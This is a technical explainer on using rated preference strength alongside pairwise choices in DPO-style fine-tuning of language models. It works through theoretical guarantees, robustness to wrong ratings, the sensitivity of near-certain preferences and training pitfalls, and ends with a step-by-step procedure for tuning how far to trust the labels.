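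Preference strength can matter even for ranking responses, if the data compare them only through a third one. Suppose two good responses have rewards of 5 and 6, and annotators compare each with a poor response that has a reward of 0. The good responses win 99.3% and 99.8% of the time. A developer would need about 4,400 of these comparisons to separate the two good responses by two standard errors, but only about 20 if annotators compared them directly.

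### Viano and colleagues' guarantees

Viano and colleagues prove that ratings can reduce the data needed to fine-tune a policy. They assume that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, that both responses in each pair are independent samples from the same policy, and that rewards lie between 0 and $R$. They also assume that the developer searches a family of policies $\Pi$ that includes the optimal policy for every reward function with values in that range.

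Their theorem for Rating DPO, which uses the rating gap as a margin, compares two errors. One is the mean squared difference between the rating gaps and the true reward gaps, $E_{\text{rating}}$. The other is a bound on the same error for rewards learned from $N$ comparisons alone:

$$E_{\text{choice}}=\frac{c\,R^2e^{4R}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N},$$

where $c$ is a constant, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the family and $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails. With the right trust in the ratings, the policy's shortfall is at most a constant times

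$$\sqrt{C\,\min(E_{\text{choice}},E_{\text{rating}})}.$$

The shortfall is measured in reward minus the penalty for leaving the reference policy. The factor $C$ measures coverage and is large if some policy in the family often gives responses that are rare in the data.

The proof treats the learned reward as a weighted average of the ratings and a reward fitted to the comparisons. The weight on the ratings is $E_{\text{choice}}/(E_{\text{choice}}+E_{\text{rating}})$, so the source with the smaller error gets more weight. If the error is 4 for the comparisons and 1 for the ratings, the ratings get a weight of 0.8. The proof then bounds the error of the average at 1.6, which is higher than the ratings' error alone. If the two errors were independent, the bound would be 0.8. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the error is within a constant factor of the better source's error.

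Ratings also lose their advantage as the dataset grows, because more comparisons lower $E_{\text{choice}}$ but more ratings of the same quality do not change $E_{\text{rating}}$. If $E_{\text{choice}}$ is 4 and $E_{\text{rating}}$ is 1 with 1,000 pairs, both are 1 with 4,000 pairs. With more pairs than that, the guarantee comes from the comparisons.

The theorem for ML-RDPO also assumes, as its loss does, that the errors in the rating gaps are independent and normally distributed with variance $V$. The shortfall is then at most of the order of

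$$\sqrt{\frac{C\,\min\!\big(e^{R}R^2,\;R^2+V\big)\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}}.$$

With $R=5$ and $V=1$, the factor for comparisons is $e^5\times 25\approx 3{,}710$ and the factor for ratings is $25+1=26$. Without ratings, a developer would need about 143 times as many pairs to get the same guarantee. With the same number of pairs, the guarantee without ratings would be about 12 times weaker.

That ratio of 143 is close to the 150 calculated for a single pair with a gap of 5, but the proof doesn't support it. The proof gives $16e^{4R}R^2$ for comparisons and $2R^2+4V$ for ratings, or about 194 billion and 54. Both versions are upper bounds on the shortfall, so they limit how much data is needed, but a very loose bound for comparisons doesn't mean that comparisons perform badly.

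The second theorem also doesn't show a benefit from combining the two kinds of feedback. Viano and colleagues note that their proof yields the same factor of $R^2+V$ for distilled DPO, which uses only ratings. Adding a choice to a rating raises the total information from 1 to at most 1.25 when $V=1$, and from 100 to at most 100.25 when $V=0.01$, the value they used in their experiments.

Their experiments don't measure the saving either, because they compare final win rates after training on a dataset of one size. Measuring it would require training each method on, say, a quarter, a half and all of the pairs. *ResponseRank* includes learning curves of this kind, but its savings came from simulated response times or from annotator agreement that required several annotations per pair.

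### Whether the exponential cost is unavoidable

Viano and colleagues write that the exponential factor is conjectured to be unavoidable with a fixed dataset of comparisons, but they cite no proof. They support the conjecture by citing *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024), which studies a different setting, where an algorithm picks the prompts and responses that annotators compare. The bound in that paper contains a factor that can be exponential in the size of the rewards, and Das and colleagues reduce the dependence on that factor to its square root.

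They also construct a case in which choosing prompts at random fails. There are 1,000 prompts with two responses each, and the reward depends on two features. On 999 of the prompts, the responses differ only in the first feature. On the remaining one, the better response is worse on the first feature but much better on the second. The better response's reward is 6.9 higher on every prompt. If a developer collects 50 comparisons on random prompts, there is about a 90% chance that she never sees the unusual prompt and that the better response wins every comparison. In that case, the usual fitting procedure, with a limit on the size of the weights, puts all the weight on the first feature and chooses the worse response on the unusual prompt, losing 6.9 in reward.

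Strength labels wouldn't repair this. An exact rating gap of 6.9 on the common prompts would fix the weight on the first feature, but it would say nothing about the second. The same limitation appears in both of Viano and colleagues' guarantees, where poor coverage multiplies the error whether or not the data include ratings. (The failure in this example is also confined to one prompt in a thousand. Das and colleagues judge a policy by its worst prompt, whereas a developer who cares about average reward would barely notice.)

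A developer who can collect new comparisons during training can also avoid the exponential growth in the number of choices needed by comparing responses that are close in quality. Measuring a gap of 10 directly, with a standard error of 0.5, would take about 88,000 choices. If there are responses in between, she can measure four steps of 2.5 and add them up, which takes about 900 choices in total.

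Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, turn this idea into a training method:

1. Fix a policy as the opponent. For each prompt, draw one response from the policy in training and one from the opponent, and ask a person to choose.
2. Train with the DPO loss plus a bonus for a high estimated chance of beating the opponent, which encourages the policy to try responses that might be better.
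3. After a set number of rounds, make the trained policy the new opponent and repeat.

The proof relies on keeping the opponent strong. If a response's reward exceeds the opponent's by at most 1, it falls short of the best response's reward by at most $20R$ times the difference between the two responses' chances of beating the opponent. When the opponent is much weaker, both chances are close to 100%, so the difference between them is close to zero. Chen and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons their method needs grows polynomially with the range of rewards, and they report better results than existing online training methods. Viano and colleagues say the exponential factor moves to lower-order terms, which matter less as the dataset grows.

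Collecting new comparisons is an alternative to collecting strength labels. New comparisons also improve coverage, which ratings of old responses can't do, but annotators have to be available throughout training. Bose, Xiong and Saha (2024) prove in *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* that combining an existing dataset with new comparisons takes fewer samples than using either alone. Neither approach helps with noise that varies between prompts.

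### Wrong and missing ratings

Saving data is only useful if the result is stable. Some labels may be wrong, small changes in the data may alter the fitted preferences, and training may go badly. Strength labels affect these problems in different ways.

Viano and colleagues tested how Rating DPO handles wrong ratings by swapping the ratings of the chosen and rejected responses in 0%, 10% or 30% of the training pairs, without changing which response was marked as chosen. The effect depended on the trust parameter $\beta_1$, where a smaller value means more trust in the ratings. With $\beta_1=1/10$, Llama-3.1-8B's win rate against GPT-4 hardly changed, but with $\beta_1=1/40$ it fell quickly as swaps increased.

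This follows from the loss. With unlimited comparisons, the best implicit gap is the true lead plus $\beta/\beta_1$ times the rating gap. Suppose the true lead and the rating gap are both 1, and $\beta=0.1$. After a swap, the rating gap is −1. At moderate trust ($\beta_1=1/10$), the best implicit gap is then $1-1=0$, so the wrong rating cancels the preference. At high trust ($\beta_1=1/40$), it is $1-4=-3$, so the wrong rating reverses the preference. With only one comparison for the pair, the swap can't reverse the preference by itself, but it lowers the initial pull towards the chosen response from 0.73 to 0.27 at moderate trust and from 0.98 to 0.02 at high trust.

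Another test added zero-mean random noise to the ratings. For all three fine-tuned models, the two settings did about equally well with a little noise, and $\beta_1=1/10$ did better with a lot. However, random noise and random swaps are fairly easy tests because the errors partly cancel across pairs. If annotators consistently give long answers two extra points, the errors are all in the same direction, and more data only teaches the policy to write longer answers.

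Viano and colleagues conclude that for any quality of rating, some value of $\beta_1$ makes Rating DPO at least as good as DPO. Their theorem sets the ratio $\beta/\beta_1$ to $E_{\text{choice}}/E_{\text{rating}}$, but nobody can calculate $E_{\text{rating}}$ without knowing the true rewards, so the developer has to find a suitable $\beta_1$ some other way.

Neither test was run on ML-RDPO, which could be more fragile. If a swapped rating gap is −1 and $V=0.01$, the loss for the pair is lowest at an implicit gap of −0.99, so a single wrong rating outweighs the annotator's choice. With $V=10$, the loss is lowest at a gap of 1.24, which agrees with the annotator's choice. The theorem for ML-RDPO doesn't cover this case because it assumes that ratings are right on average.

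ML-RDPO can handle missing ratings. When Viano and colleagues removed half of the ratings and trained Mistral-7B, ML-RDPO still did better than DPO. In their theorem for this case, the factor for ratings is divided by the share of pairs that are rated, so it doubles when only half are rated. With the earlier figures, it would rise from 26 to 52, still far below 3,710. By contrast, Rating DPO would first need a separate model to predict the missing ratings. The analysis of ML-RDPO assumes that ratings are missing at random. If annotators skip the pairs they find hardest, the remaining ratings could be unrepresentative.

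#### How much the trust parameter matters

For the five values of each setting that Viano and colleagues tried on Zephyr-7B, the AlpacaEval win rates, from least to most trust, were:

| Rating DPO: $\beta_1$ | Win rate | ML-RDPO: $V$ | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.7% | 1 | 2.4% |
| 1/10 | 23.4% | 1/10 | 17.7% |
| 1/40 | 17.8% | 1/50 | 19.1% |
| 1/100 | 16.0% | 1/100 | 23.5% |
| 1/125 | 15.2% | 1/200 | 19.6% |

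Before fine-tuning, the model scored 15.1%. Trusting the ratings too much removed most of the gain from Rating DPO, while trusting them too little left the model below its starting score with both methods. Rating DPO with $\beta_1=1$ is close to ordinary DPO, so a guarantee of doing at least as well as DPO is of little use if DPO makes the model worse. The standard errors are between 0.5 and 1.5 points, so the differences among the better ML-RDPO settings could partly be due to chance.

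The best setting also changed with model size. For SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, it was $\beta_1=0.005$, a twentieth of the value that worked for Zephyr-7B. In the theory, how much to trust the ratings depends only on the errors in the ratings and the comparisons, and Viano and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't explain why the ratings should get more weight when the model is smaller.

### Small changes in near-certain preferences

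Even if every label is right, a fitted preference can depend heavily on small differences in the data. Suppose A and C each beat B 99% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A and C have the same reward, so each beats the other half the time. If A beat B 98% of the time instead, its chance of beating C would fall to 33%, and at 99.9% it would rise to 91%.

Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, derive this from the fact that reward gaps add up. The gap between A and C is the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C, so

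$$p_{AC}=\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_{AB}}{1-p_{AB}}+\log\frac{p_{BC}}{1-p_{BC}}\right).$$

In the example, $p_{BC}$ is 1%. With $p_{AB}=98\%$, the two terms are 3.89 and −4.60, and $\sigma(-0.70)=0.33$. Differentiating with respect to $p_{AB}$ gives

$$\frac{\partial p_{AC}}{\partial p_{AB}}=\frac{p_{AC}(1-p_{AC})}{p_{AB}(1-p_{AB})}.$$

When A and C tie, the numerator is 0.25. If both beat B 60% of the time, the denominator is 0.24, and a small change in A's record against B changes its predicted chance against C by about the same amount. If both beat B 99% of the time, the denominator is 0.0099, and the model magnifies a small change about 25 times. The denominator is the information in a binary choice, so the choices that provide the least information about a gap are also those where small errors most distort other predictions.

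Xu and Kankanhalli prove that the magnification has no upper limit in any smooth model in which the chance of winning rises with the difference in reward and approaches 0 and 1 at the extremes, not just those that use the logistic function. But the magnification is large only in a small region. If all combinations of $p_{AB}$ and $p_{BC}$ were equally common, the Bradley–Terry model would magnify small changes in $p_{AB}$ more than twofold in about 7% of them and more than tenfold in 0.3%. The region is smaller in models of rankings of three or more options, but longer rankings cost more to collect.

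To see whether a trained language model behaves in this way, Xu and Kankanhalli used DPO to fine-tune Llama-3-8B-Instruct on invented preferences about dogs, cats and birds. The first animal was preferred to the second in 99% of the examples, while the share in which the second was preferred to the third varied between models from 0% to 100%. The data never compared the first with the third. They then asked each model 200 times which of those two it preferred. Comparatively small changes in the data moved the models from almost never choosing the first animal to almost always choosing it. Some of these swings happened where the formula does not predict high sensitivity, which they suggest may be due to the model's existing biases or to difficulties in training. The experiment confirms that DPO can react sharply to such data but only partly supports the explanation.

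#### Do strength labels help?

Ratings of preference strength can save data if the loss uses them as targets. Suppose independent ratings put A and C each 4.6 log-odds ahead of B, with a standard error of 0.5 for each lead. The estimated gap between A and C then has a standard error of 0.7, so one standard error either way puts A's chance of being preferred to C between about 33% and 67%. Estimating the leads this precisely from choices alone would take about 400 comparisons for each lead.

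Targets also make the result depend less on when training stops. If training with the ordinary loss stops when the pull is 0.02 for the pair A and B and 0.01 for the pair C and B, the gaps are 3.9 and 4.6, so A's predicted chance of being preferred to C is 33%. With regression towards equal targets, the same remaining pulls leave the gaps only 0.01 apart, so A and C practically tie. A margin doesn't have this benefit, because it adds the same amount to both gaps and they stay 0.7 apart.

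In DPO with $\beta=0.1$, that difference of 0.7 means training has changed the odds between A and C by a factor of about 1,100.

But a wrong target adds a new source of error. If A's lead over B is recorded one grade too low, and a grade counts as 1 unit of reward, A's chance against C falls from 50% to 27%. Grades with a ceiling can also make results agree consistently on a wrong answer. If A and C are both graded "much better" than B, regression treats them as equally good, even if A is worth ten times as much as C.

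Xu and Kankanhalli describe a trade-off between representing near-certain preferences faithfully and weakening them to make the model less sensitive. They suggest that faithful representation may suit models that only suppress unsafe behaviour in a narrow area, and that weakened preferences may suit general-purpose models. With strength labels, a developer could make this choice for each pair, keeping large gaps only where people said the difference was large.

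### What can go wrong during training

The DPO loss can fall even when training makes both the chosen and the rejected response less probable, which is called likelihood displacement. Suppose a policy initially gives the chosen and rejected responses 10% of the time each. After training, it gives the chosen response 5% of the time and the rejected one 0.1%. With $\beta=0.1$, the implicit gap has risen from 0 to 0.39 and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.52, even though the share of responses that nobody compared has grown from 80% to 95%.

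Noam Razin and colleagues studied this effect in 2025. Rating gaps don't prevent it, but regression can limit it. Regression with a target of 0.39 would stop widening the gap at this point. Ordinary DPO would keep widening it with a pull of 0.40, and adding a margin of 1 would raise the pull to 0.65.

Other methods stop the chosen response from becoming less probable, for example by adding a term that trains the policy to imitate it. Viano and colleagues doubt that this is desirable when the chosen response is poor. A developer might therefore add the imitation term only for chosen responses rated at least 8 out of 10, and let lower-rated ones become less probable.

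Ratings may also let a developer keep pairs she would otherwise discard. Viano and colleagues report that Nvidia trained Nemotron-4 340B on 300,000 pairs and filtered only loosely for the quality of the chosen response. They think poor chosen responses did no harm because they had low ratings.

Some losses are also harder to train with. In Viano and colleagues' experiments, IPO, like distilled DPO, needed a tenth of the usual learning rate. Both use squared errors. Under ordinary DPO, the pull from one pair can't exceed 1, but under a squared error it equals the distance from the target, so one pair that is off by 8 can outweigh 31 others that are off by 0.2 each. This probably doesn't fully explain the lower learning rate, because ML-RDPO trained well at the usual rate even though its squared error had a weight of 100.

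Viano and colleagues prove that adding another penalty, the chi-squared divergence, means that the data only need to cover the responses of the best policy instead of those of every policy in the family. But in practice they found that it could make training numerically unstable. This is probably because the penalty uses the ratio between the two policies' probabilities instead of its logarithm. If a response has 300 tokens and each becomes 10% more probable, the logarithm of the ratio is about 29, but the ratio itself is about 2.6 trillion.

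### Choosing how far to trust the labels

1. **Split the data by prompt.** Use one part for training, one for choosing settings and one for a final test. If possible, take the held-out judgements from annotators who didn't label the training data, so that one person's habits can't make her labels look more accurate than they are.
2. **Put the labels in units of reward.** Find the number that, multiplied by the strength labels, best predicts other annotators' choices under the Bradley–Terry model. Unless the labels are payments, check whether each grade needs its own number.
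3. **Estimate their error.** When two people label the same pair, half the average squared difference between their labels estimates the variance of one label. After conversion to units of reward, this gives a first guess for $V$. It will be too low if annotators share a bias.
4. **Try a wide range of trust, including none.** For Rating DPO, keep $\beta\beta_1/(\beta+\beta_1)$ constant, so that more trust doesn't also mean a weaker penalty. To keep it at 0.1, for example, use $\beta=0.2$ and $\beta_1=0.2$ for a ratio of 1, and $\beta=0.5$ and $\beta_1=0.125$ for a ratio of 4. Tune the learning rate separately for each kind of loss.
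5. **Run two controls at the most promising setting.** Shuffle the strengths among the pairs in one, and give every pair the average strength in the other. If either does as well as the real labels, the gain doesn't come from preference strength.
6. **Compare the policies, not their losses.** Changing the trust parameter changes the loss, so its values aren't comparable. Have people choose between the policies' responses to held-out prompts, and record how strongly they prefer them. With 800 prompts, the margin of error on a win rate is about 3.5 percentage points, and getting it down to 2 takes about 2,400. Also check whether implicit gaps rise with held-out strengths, and whether well-rated chosen responses are becoming less probable.
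7. **Damage the labels deliberately.** Swap 10% and then 30% of the strengths and train again. Add a consistent error too, such as extra points for long answers. If the policy falls below the one trained without strength labels, reduce the trust. When two settings perform about equally well, prefer the one that withstands more damage.
8. **Repeat the search when the project changes.** As comparisons accumulate, the theorem for Rating DPO implies that ratings of the same quality deserve less trust, so a value chosen in a small pilot may be too high for the full dataset. A new model size or a new group of annotators can also change the best value. Use the final test set only once, after fixing the settings.
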